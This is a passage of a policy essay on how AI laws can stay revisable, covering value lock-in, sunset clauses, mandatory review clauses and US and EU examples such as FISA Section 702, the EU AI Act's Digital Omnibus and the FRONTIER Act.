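When a rule is meant to be temporary, the powers it grants may matter more than its end date. Suppose a legislature gives the cabinet one year of emergency authority to replace police officers with AI systems loyal to the cabinet. Extending that authority would require a new vote, but the cabinet would already have a loyal police force when legislators met to vote. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders against dangerous models are much safer in this respect, because they would give the Secretary of Commerce no control over police, courts or elections.

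The same process could also be useful. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that the leading country might pause frontier AI development for one month and extend the pause if decision-makers needed longer. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on track for a near-best outcome.) A world convention could likewise adopt a constitution for one year while it kept negotiating. Jacob Watts, a commenter on the post, replied that a series of ever longer conventions might itself gradually lead to lock-in. Another commenter expected opponents to see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one. Both worries seem fair, and they are most serious if the people who decide on an extension also gain power from it.

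### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal software would give anyone stable values or control of the world. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values. He says that software's values often change too, and that although software does not age, it "consistently rots".

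Hanson adds that immortal beings could go on competing with one another. One power would have to win before it could impose its values everywhere. Hanson thinks MacAskill offers only one way this might happen, an AI that improves so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. AI has advanced very fast since he wrote, but fast progress by several competitors is different from one of them pulling far ahead.

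Hanson's point about software applies less to an institution that can reload its original AGI. But an AI that is repeatedly reset may learn more slowly than a competitor's, so resetting is safe only for a power with no serious rivals. His objection therefore barely weakens the claim that a dominant power could preserve its rules, but it gives some reason to doubt that such a power will exist.

Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy could cause the problem it is meant to prevent, because an authority strong enough to carry it out could freeze values itself. In the book, MacAskill hopes humanity will put off irreversible decisions, perhaps for centuries, while people debate which values are best. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

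MacAskill recognises part of the difficulty in his "lock-in paradox", the idea that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson's warning still seems right, because a body able to stop powerful countries from competing would already have much of the control over force needed to make a constitution permanent. Unrestrained competition is also dangerous, since it may favour whichever ideology is best at winning wars. Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central regulation would make them converge much faster.

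### Constitutions that allow amendments

A constitution can include rules for changing it. An AI that upheld the US Constitution would have to uphold Article V, which sets out the amendment process. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except those it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. AI enforcement might then protect a democracy from coups without preventing reform.

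This answers the claim that AI enforcement must freeze the law, but constitutions have never changed only by formal amendment. In 1954 the US Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools violated the Fourteenth Amendment, whose text had not changed since 1868. If the justices had been able to consult the amendment's authors, some of whom accepted segregated schools, they might have received a different answer.

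Madison and Hamilton are awkward examples because an AI enforcing the first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, would presumably have stopped them from replacing it. The Articles required every state to agree to an amendment. Both men attended the convention of 1787, which wrote a replacement that took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

An amendment procedure is also of little use unless voters can change their minds. MacAskill points out that rulers could choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps eventually those of people's children. Most of the population might then sincerely support the regime and have no wish to amend it, even though they still could.

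### Whether AI could make revision cheaper

Governments have begun to use AI to write laws. Kolt writes that a Brazilian city did so in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to do it nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly has similar plans for regulations. AI could find every statute that relies on an old definition and draft the necessary changes together. It could also rewrite companies' tests and paperwork for a new rule, which would give them less reason to defend the old one.

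The benefit could be large. In the earlier example, a legislature has a 40 percent chance of having chosen the wrong rule, and the right one is worth 100. If switching to the right rule loses 80 of that value, the initial choice has an expected value of 68. If AI cuts that loss to 40, the expected value rises to 84.

AI agents can also work with much longer texts than people can. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could write rules in advance that apply only if a particular technology appears. They would not have to negotiate again when it did, though a longer treaty gives them more to disagree about at the start.

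However, drafting seldom holds up a reform. The EU took years to change its rules on gene-edited plants because governments and members of parliament disagreed about labels, patents and organic farming. AI might help them find a compromise, but they would still have to accept it. AI could equally help companies write objections and find grounds for lawsuits.

Making laws very easy to revise would also cause problems. Kolt warns that AI might produce new rules too quickly for people to know what the law is at a given time. Many agencies would probably rely on the same few models, so one model's mistake could end up in many laws. A legislature could let AI prepare revisions but require people to vote on them. It could also instruct any AI that enforces the law to apply the latest version, regardless of what the original drafters would have thought of it.

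## Do sunset clauses work?

AI could make a replacement law quicker to draft, but legislators would still have to find time to pass it. An outdated law can survive for decades because nobody gets round to replacing it. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. *After the sunset*, a study of what temporary laws leave behind, describes the difference between temporary and permanent laws as one of default, meaning what happens to the law if nobody acts.

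### Reversing the default

In the US Congress, a bill usually has to pass a committee and a full vote in each chamber, and then needs the president's signature. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal clears each of these five steps with probability 0.7, independently of the others. It then passes about 17 percent of the time (0.7^5). A law without a sunset clause would therefore survive a repeal proposal 83 percent of the time, while a law with one would survive only the 17 percent of the time that a renewal proposal passes.

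Real legislatures renew expiring laws much more often than this. Legislators who dislike parts of a law often still prefer it to no law, so they agree more easily to renew it than to rewrite it. If each body agrees to a renewal with probability 0.95, the renewal passes 77 percent of the time. The bodies also don't decide independently, because one party may control several of them and the same lobbyists visit them all. They can also try more than once. Even at 17 percent per attempt, four attempts give roughly an even chance of success, and Congress can pass a short extension to allow time for them.

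A high renewal rate would be fine if legislators kept the good laws and dropped the bad ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 expiring laws are worth keeping. If legislators renew 95 percent of those and 60 percent of the rest, they drop 3 good laws and 16 bad ones. If they renew 17 percent of each kind, they drop 33 bad laws but also 50 good ones. A sunset clause therefore helps only if legislators know enough, and care enough, to tell good laws from bad ones.

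### From Jefferson to the state sunset laws

Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, quoted in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he wrote that each one "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He got the number from mortality tables, which implied that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under nineteen years. After that, most people living under a law would never have had a say in it. Jefferson argued that giving later generations the power to repeal laws was not enough, because repeal is harder than letting a law expire. A new proposal has to get past procedural checks, factions and corrupt representatives. Political scientists now make much the same argument about veto players.

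Madison objected in 1790 that property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry, that the uncertainty would discourage work and investment, and that people who wanted to revive the old laws would fight bitterly with those who wanted new ones. Both the uncertainty and the political fights have since occurred.

McKinley's *Sunrises without Sunsets* defines a sunset law as one that requires periodic review of the reasons for keeping a law or an agency. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years roughly three dozen American states had one. Several states later suspended theirs, partly because legislators spent much time reviewing minor licensing boards and closed few of them.

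In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt compare the states' results and find the most consistent economic gains where whole agencies have sunset dates, though the gains vary considerably between states. They think the clauses work best when legislators might let an agency expire and must actively choose to keep it. States that review their agencies seriously may also be better governed in other ways, which could explain some of the gains. An economic gain also doesn't show whether a safety rule was worth keeping.

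Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws are a good idea. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, sees them as a way to act on a newly recognised risk and decide again once more is known. Kysar (2011) replies in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses do not usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that lawmakers should prefer permanent laws. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, find this convincing for taxes but not for every field. Taxes do seem to be a special case, since Congress made the 2001 tax cuts expire after ten years largely to satisfy its own budget rules, with no plan to learn anything in the meantime. AI is closer to the situation Gersen has in mind, but the record of American surveillance law suggests that a sunset clause does not by itself give lawmakers the information they need.

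### Surveillance powers

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times, including in 2010 and 2011, with no important changes. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using one of them, Section 215, to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress let the provisions lapse on 1 June 2015, and a day later passed a law that renewed them but ended the bulk collection. They expired again in March 2020, after the House, the Senate and President Trump failed to agree on a new version.

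The deadlines of 2010 and 2011 achieved little because the public, and many legislators, did not know how the government was using the law. By 2015 they knew, and supporters of bulk collection, rather than its opponents, needed to win a vote. An AI law with an expiry date but no reporting duties could easily be renewed as this law was in 2010 and 2011.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, has a longer record. It lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. Messages that Americans send to a target end up in the same database, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Congress renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and critics demanded a warrant requirement each time.

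The 2024 renewal did not require a warrant for the FBI's searches of Section 702 data, but it wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for these searches into law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI already had such rules before 2024, so the renewal does not explain the whole drop. But an agency that needs Congress to renew its authority every few years has a good reason to reduce complaints before the vote.

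In 2026 Congress passed several short extensions of Section 702 while it argued about warrants, and by early June a three-year renewal with moderate reforms looked possible. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) describes Pulte as a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's perceived foes. Democrats said they would not renew a surveillance power that he would oversee. The House rejected an extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected this to be the section's first meaningful lapse, since the Senate had barely missed its deadline in 2024.

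The surveillance itself continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the law lets existing court authorisations run until they expire, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March 2026. Once that authorisation ends, the government will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each target.

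This arrangement prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also removed much of the pressure on Congress to act. Almost six months after the lapse, legislators had still not restored the section. Its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. According to *Don't put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* (Starks, 2026), advocacy groups led by Demand Progress objected that legislators would have no proper debate or separate vote, which would defeat much of the purpose of a sunset clause. By 18 November the negotiators had not decided.

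### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they warn one another or the government about cyber threats. Despite support from both parties, it expired at the end of its ten-year term on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. The funding bill that ended the shutdown revived it on 12 November, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reports. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026. Four days later President Trump signed another extension, which Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as retroactive to the original expiry. A stopgap funding bill has since moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

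Most of the delay comes from Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will not accept a long renewal unless Congress also bars the government from pressuring social media companies over what people post. The equivalent House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew the law until 2035. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House has put a ten-year extension into its version of the defence bill, but the Senate has not.

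Paul is using the deadline to get something else he wants, and sunset clauses make this easy because blocking a renewal is enough to end the law. In an even clearer case in 2017, Texas's lieutenant governor held up a bill to renew several agencies, including the one that licenses doctors, to force a special session on which public toilets transgender people could use. Legislators renewed the agencies in that session, and the toilet bill failed. The Democrats' refusal to renew Section 702 is easier to defend, since it matters who will control a surveillance power.

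The damage from uncertainty about the information-sharing law is hard to measure. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change among those already sharing, but he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged others from starting. When Congress revived the law for about eleven weeks in November 2025, Cybersecurity Dive observed that companies that had stopped sharing might not want to resume with another expiry date so close. Such hesitation is a mild version of what Madison feared. *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation*, a 2015 law review article, treats the expectation of renewal as just as important as renewal itself, which is probably true for a company planning its spending.

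The deadline has not led Congress to update the law either. Congress has so far focused on whether to keep the old text for a few more months. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the law's definitions do not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks they arguably cover a lot of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add things like distillation attacks.

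### Drug-review fees

Sunset clauses have worked much more smoothly for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, but only for five years. In return, the FDA promised to finish its reviews within set times. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) counts six renewals, the latest in 2022. Congress has changed the programme over that time. The fees originally paid only for work between an application and a decision, but now also support early drug development and safety monitoring after a drug goes on sale.

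The parties start work on renewal early. The current authority ends in September 2027, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*, but the agency held its first public meeting on the next renewal in July 2025. Agreeing on terms then took 127 negotiating sessions, Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026*. The FDA published the result on 14 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). It must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, more than eight months before the authority ends. By contrast, the House committee responsible for the information-sharing law approved a renewal bill in the same month the law expired.

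Both sides would also suffer from a lapse. Industry fees covered 7 percent of the programme's costs in 1993 and 75 percent in 2023, so without them the FDA could not pay many of its reviewers and companies would wait longer for decisions. Legislators therefore can no longer seriously threaten to let the programme end. They vote on the details every five years but hardly consider whether the industry should be paying its regulator, although some critics worry that the money affects the judgment of the FDA's scientists. Congress generally makes no changes to the terms that the agency and the companies have negotiated. The sunset clause has kept the programme fairly current, but each renewal has further entrenched the basic arrangement.

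### What an expired law leaves behind

*After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can go on affecting behaviour after it expires, if that behaviour never depended on enforcement. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, suggest using this effect deliberately. For instance, a city might ban smoking in bars for a few years and then let owners choose. Some bars would probably stay smoke-free because their owners had found that customers liked it.

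An AI law could work the same way. If developers had to publish safety frameworks for five years, customers and insurers might keep asking for them after the law expired. But a bad rule can also have lasting effects. Auditors trained to look for the wrong dangers would not immediately retrain when the rule expired, and companies might keep software built around an obsolete definition. A sunset clause makes the legal text easier to remove, but it preserves less option value than the text alone would suggest.

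### Sunset clauses in AI laws

Few AI laws have an expiry date, and neither the EU AI Act nor California's frontier law does. The European Commission's power to change the EU's compute threshold has a five-year term, which began in August 2024, but it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Jones and Quandt would call this automatic renewal a habit rather than a choice. It does little harm here, because the power exists to keep the law adjustable.

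Utah is the main exception. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 with a repeal date one year later. It required businesses to disclose that they were using generative AI if a customer asked, and members of licensed professions, such as doctors, to do so without being asked. It also created a state office that could relax rules for companies testing new products. In March 2025 legislators postponed the repeal to 1 July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duties, so that professionals had to volunteer the information only in high-risk situations, such as giving medical or financial advice.

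Utah's law had a short trial, then a correction and a longer second term, which is roughly what supporters of sunset clauses hope for. But conditions were unusually easy in Utah, where one party controls the legislature and the governor's office, and few people had much to lose from the law either way. Legislators also had less than a year of experience with the law, so they were probably responding more to complaints than to evidence of its effects.

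Sponsors in Congress have tended to put time limits on particular powers. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. Renewing one of the FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders against dangerous models would require a new finding, so it would be an active choice, but the same official would make that choice each time. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. The draft would also have renewed the information-sharing law through fiscal 2035.

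### MacAskill's reauthorisation proposal

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless reauthorised. He thinks this is especially important where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as on rights for AI systems or the use of resources in space. The same may be true of governing a project to build AGI. The proposal follows from his argument that AGI could make commitments last indefinitely. If he is right, an expiry date is much easier to include at the start than to add later.

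Twenty years is a very long time in AI, so MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation. Suppose a law expires once the world has done 20 times as much AI computation as it did in the law's first year. If the yearly amount stayed constant, the law would last 20 years. If it tripled every year, the total would reach 13 times the first year's amount after three years, and the law would expire about a quarter of the way through the fourth. A law with this kind of limit would expire sooner if AI advanced quickly and later if progress stalled.

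A sunset clause tied to computation would be awkward to use, though. In the same example, renewing the law for the same amount of computation would extend it by only nine months. Governments can't yet independently verify the computation in one company's training run, let alone the world's total. Legislators also need time to hold hearings and reach a compromise, and more computation would not necessarily speed that up. A calendar expiry date, with an earlier vote if computation passes some level, would keep most of the benefit and be easier to administer.

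A reauthorisation clause would also do little to stop a cabinet that already had an AI police force loyal to it when its authority ran out. The drafters would have to make the cabinet's control of the police expire too, perhaps by training the police systems to stop obeying the cabinet on that date unless an independent legislature had voted to renew its authority. This approach would depend on the same reliable alignment that a permanent constitution would need.

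### How long an AI law should last

Frequent expiry dates can help legislators correct mistakes sooner, but they also give a good law more chances to lapse by accident. A compute threshold can be badly out of date within 15 months. With annual votes, legislators would catch a mistake after six months on average, compared with two and a half years if they voted every five years, but only if they examined the law properly every time. Suppose each renewal carries a 5 percent chance that a good law lapses by accident. The chance of at least one lapse in ten years would then be 40 percent with annual votes and about 10 percent with votes every five years.

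Very short terms also discourage people from taking a law seriously. A testing system that costs $10 million to set up costs $2 million a year if the law lasts five years, but $10 million if it lasts one. Companies with the shorter term will build the cheapest system they can, and experts will hesitate to join an agency that may close next year. The information-sharing law has been extended for a few months at a time without being modernised, though Paul's blockade is partly responsible. The five-year cycle, by contrast, gives the FDA and the drug companies time to negotiate real changes.

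A term of about five years therefore seems reasonable for the main parts of an AI regime, such as its regulator, the dangers it covers and the duties of developers. A first term of two or three years might be better where important evidence is likely to arrive soon. Sunset clauses are unsuitable for technical numbers, which need to change faster than any legislature can vote. Emergency powers should last only weeks or months, because they are the easiest to abuse.

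An expiry date at the end of the fiscal year makes a law's renewal depend on the annual fight over government funding, as happened with the information-sharing law in 2025. A spring date would avoid that. Drafters should also say what happens after a lapse. Letting existing duties continue for a few months would protect against accidental lapses, but a full year might let Congress put off the decision, as it has with Section 702.

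One serious objection to any sunset clause in an AI safety law is that AI developers might be happy to see their obligations expire, whereas drug companies want the FDA's fees renewed because they need their products approved. Developers would need a majority in both chambers to repeal a permanent law, but they might need only one friendly committee chair to block a renewal. Legislators can reduce this danger by making something the developers want expire on the same date. For example, if a federal law overrode state AI laws, that override could expire with the federal duties, so a company that blocked the renewal would be subject to state laws again.

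## Do mandatory reviews keep rules up to date?

A law with a five-year sunset clause can be out of date after two years, so its drafters still need a way to correct it before it expires. They have four main options. None of them ends the law if officials do nothing, which makes them safer than a sunset clause but easier to neglect.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | An official must examine a rule by a set date and report on it | The rule stays as it is |
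| Delegated authority | The legislature lets an agency change listed parts of a rule, often subject to a veto | The rule stays as it is |
| Trigger | The statute contains a duty that begins only when a stated condition is met | The duty may never begin, if an official has to confirm the condition |
| Regulatory sandbox | A company tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulator | The test ends and the normal rules apply |

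A legislature might, for example, write audit duties that begin only if a government test finds that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. No one would pay for audits unless the danger appeared, and legislators wouldn't have to pass a new law during a crisis. But someone has to run the test, and Winter and Bullock point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing, so an agency created after the danger appeared would probably be too late.

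### What became of American reviews

American presidents have told agencies to review their old rules since at least 1978. Jimmy Carter ordered periodic reviews, Ronald Reagan issued his own order in 1981, George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to examine all their rules in 1992, and Bill Clinton set up another review programme. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, investigated the results of these and similar efforts.

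They identified 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and looked for what they call planned adaptation. This requires committing in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch, and making an organised effort to gather new evidence for doing so. Only five qualified.

The others failed in different ways. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without studying what the rules had done. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

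McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. But the search probably didn't miss many successes, because agencies like to publicise them.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, Wansley (2016) blames agencies' incentives to do nothing, pressure from regulated companies and competing priorities. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. Agencies can also look weak when they change their minds. More surprisingly, the companies and campaigners who had fought over a rule seldom asked for a review of it. McCray and colleagues guess that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners expect to be outspent if they contest the rule again.

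The common objection that agencies ignore reviews when they face no consequences for doing so is therefore well supported, at least for reviews ordered by presidents. Congress got better results with air pollution, where outsiders could sue.

### Thirty years of air quality reviews

In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common air pollutants every five years. Legislators added the requirement as a last-minute detail while reconciling two versions of a bill. The EPA's research staff summarise the evidence on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency.

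The EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. Lead is probably the worst case. The agency set a limit in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 percent. A court had ordered a review three years earlier.

Even so, the agency eventually reviewed all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. The reviews of soot and dust also changed what the EPA measured. It first limited the total weight of particles in the air, then particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked the smallest ones most strongly to illness. AI regulators may need to make a similar change if training compute turns out to be the wrong measure of danger.

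This review mattered a great deal because controlling particles may account for roughly two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation. McCray and colleagues cite one estimate that it accounts for 90 percent of the benefits of the Clean Air Act rules, and that those rules account for about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation. The estimates are very uncertain.

Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. McCray and colleagues think a scheduled review encourages research in general, because few funders will pay to study a question that officials regard as closed. If legislators announced they would reconsider a compute threshold in two years, researchers would have a reason to start measuring its errors now.

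Five years is too long for most technical rules on AI, and aviation offers an alternative. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident but leaves changing the rules to the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics accused officials of resisting the board's advice. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80 percent of them. An AI accident board could likewise respond as evidence arrived, though it would probably miss harms that build up without an accident.

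In all five successful programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. An agency that judged how well its own rules worked would have a reason to be lenient.

### What the European Commission must review and may change

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act is an unusually detailed review clause. Once a year the European Commission must assess whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need amending, and send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider wider questions, such as whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list. A general evaluation of the Act is due by 2 August 2029.

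The Commission can make some changes by itself. It can add or remove uses within the existing high-risk areas, change the paperwork that companies must prepare, and adjust the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Only the legislators can add a banned practice or a new high-risk area.

The EU's safeguards answer much of critics' worry that delegation will let unelected officials make the law. Legislators may delegate only "non-essential" parts of a law, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) restates that either the Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, extend that period by another three, or take the power back at any time. A veto is harder to use than it sounds, because Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those who vote. But the Commission cannot use these powers to make a new kind of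 AI illegal, and a mistake about paperwork is fairly easy to correct. Delegating a power to shut companies down would be much harder to defend.

### Why the EU amended its law so soon

The Digital Omnibus was the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

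The two new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The legislators also added a ninth banned practice, which covers child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. This ban applies from 2 December 2026.

Unfinished standards are the best explanation for the delay. The European Parliament and Council of the EU blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and the first standard did not in fact appear until October 2026. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet detailed duties for at least two months with no official standard to follow.

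The Commission had originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. The legislators dropped this trigger and kept the dates. They had good reasons. Companies cannot easily plan for an unknown date, and because many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them, industry could have postponed the law by writing slowly. But legislators will face the same problem in late 2027 if the remaining standards are late again.

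Lobbying probably explains more of the permanent changes. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) mentions repeated complaints from industry and others about compliance costs as well as late standards. The European Commission also mentioned competitiveness and lighter burdens in its proposal. Late standards cannot explain why the legislators moved most AI in machinery to separate rules for that industry, or why companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

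But industry did not get everything. Sidley notes that companies claiming an exemption from the high-risk rules must still register their systems, a requirement the Commission had proposed ending. The legislators also kept a strict test for using sensitive personal data to look for bias, and gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers to investigate and fine some providers.

There is less evidence of learning. The legislators wrote that experience with the parts of the Act already in force could inform the rest. This may be partly true of the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025, though the experience they cited came from "stakeholders", including companies that wanted the duty relaxed. The high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody knew whether they prevented harm, and the legislators had learned only that the EU was not ready to put them into effect.

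The new ban is a better example. Legislators cite the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024, and users of xAI's chatbot Grok had caused an outcry around the start of 2026 by making large numbers of nudified images. The legislators also mention the annual review of banned practices. However, the Council received that year's review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on 20 May 2026, thirteen days after negotiators had agreed on the ban. The legislators may have known what the review would say, but the outcry seems a likelier cause of the ban.

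An approaching deadline probably did more than the review clause to get the Act amended. If legislators had done nothing, the duties would have begun on 2 August without the standards, and hardly anyone wanted that. A sunset clause creates much the same pressure.

### What the delay does to later reviews

The legislators changed the dates when the duties begin but kept the review timetable. The first broad review is now due on the same day that the duties for AI in products begin. By then the Commission will have eight months of experience with the rules for stand-alone systems and none with the rules for products, so its report could be on time but contain very little.

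The delay also exempts more products from the rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is a system meant for use by public authorities, whose provider has until August 2030 to comply. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. It would also have a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the tool safer.

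Sandboxes could supply some of the missing evidence. Every EU country must set up at least one, alone or jointly with other countries, where companies can test AI under official supervision before selling it, sometimes with real users. But the Omnibus gave governments an extra year to open them, until August 2027, four months before the first duties for high-risk AI start. The results may also be too favorable, since companies with the most troubling products are unlikely to volunteer.

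### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 both chambers voted to repeal and replace it. According to The Framework Newsletter (2026), the new bill, SB 189, came from the governor's working group. It removes the 2024 law's core duties, including mandatory impact assessments of high-risk systems, and relies on lighter disclosure rules.

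Colorado's original law was evidently not entrenched, partly because it had not yet taken effect. At that stage, few companies have finished complying with a law and no auditors depend on it for their income. But that is also when legislators know least about it. Colorado's legislators had heard a lot about what the assessments would cost, but had no results showing whether the assessments reduced discrimination. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, within a single statute. Colorado could have learned more by first applying the duties to a small group, such as the state government's own AI systems, and deciding about everyone else a year later.

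### Review and revocation in the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted faster reviews. Under the July 2026 U.S. House text, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue rules for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Large developers would also have to review their frameworks every year and publish their reasons for any major change within 30 days.

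The Under Secretary would review the rules every year but update them only where he or she thought it necessary, and would not have to publish a conclusion, though the bill would require a published explanation for the less frequent review of its thresholds. Changing the rules would also mean inviting public comments and answering them, which often takes American agencies more than a year. Outsiders could probably sue if the Under Secretary skipped the review, but would find it hard to challenge a completed review that changed nothing.

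The bill is tougher on the independent verifiers that assess the largest developers, since they would lose their licences if their methods became obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a developer it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for not freezing "a single testing method into statute" and for letting verifiers compete. Competition improves on an ordinary review clause because a verifier that fell behind could lose its business, whereas an agency with an outdated rule loses very little.

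However, the Under Secretary would first have to decide that the methods were obsolete, and the bill doesn't define "obsolete" or set dates for checking. Suppose three verifiers served the five or so largest developers, and all three relied on similar tests. A breakthrough that defeated those tests would require the Under Secretary to revoke every licence at once, leaving nobody to do the assessments. The Under Secretary would then be tempted to decide that the methods were still barely adequate. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on corrective action, and these could give verifiers a fixed period to update their tests before revocation, which would make revocation easier to carry out.

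It is unclear whether the November revision keeps these provisions, because Hashim, Irwin and Ford do not discuss verifiers' licences or the yearly review.

### Companies that comply early

Frequent rule changes can put companies that comply early at a disadvantage. McCray and colleagues consider this one of the better reasons agencies dislike reviews, since it seems unfair to make someone comply with a rule that officials may soon relax. According to the Framework Newsletter, some AI companies spent 2025 preparing for Colorado's original law. In Europe, a company that had its hiring software ready for August 2026 paid for up to sixteen months of compliance that its competitors could skip.

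Each repeal makes companies think the next one more likely, so fewer of them prepare for new rules. Suppose a company can prepare early for $1 million, or wait and do it in a rush for $1.5 million. If it waits and legislators drop the rule, it pays nothing. Waiting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of the rule being dropped is more than one in three, because two-thirds of $1.5 million is $1 million. The companies' lack of preparation then becomes an argument for another delay.

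Legislators can limit this problem by giving notice. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. A regulator could also accept compliance with the old version of a rule for a fixed time, perhaps two years, so that companies that prepared early would not have to pay for compliance twice. A shorter period would be better if the old version had proved dangerous.

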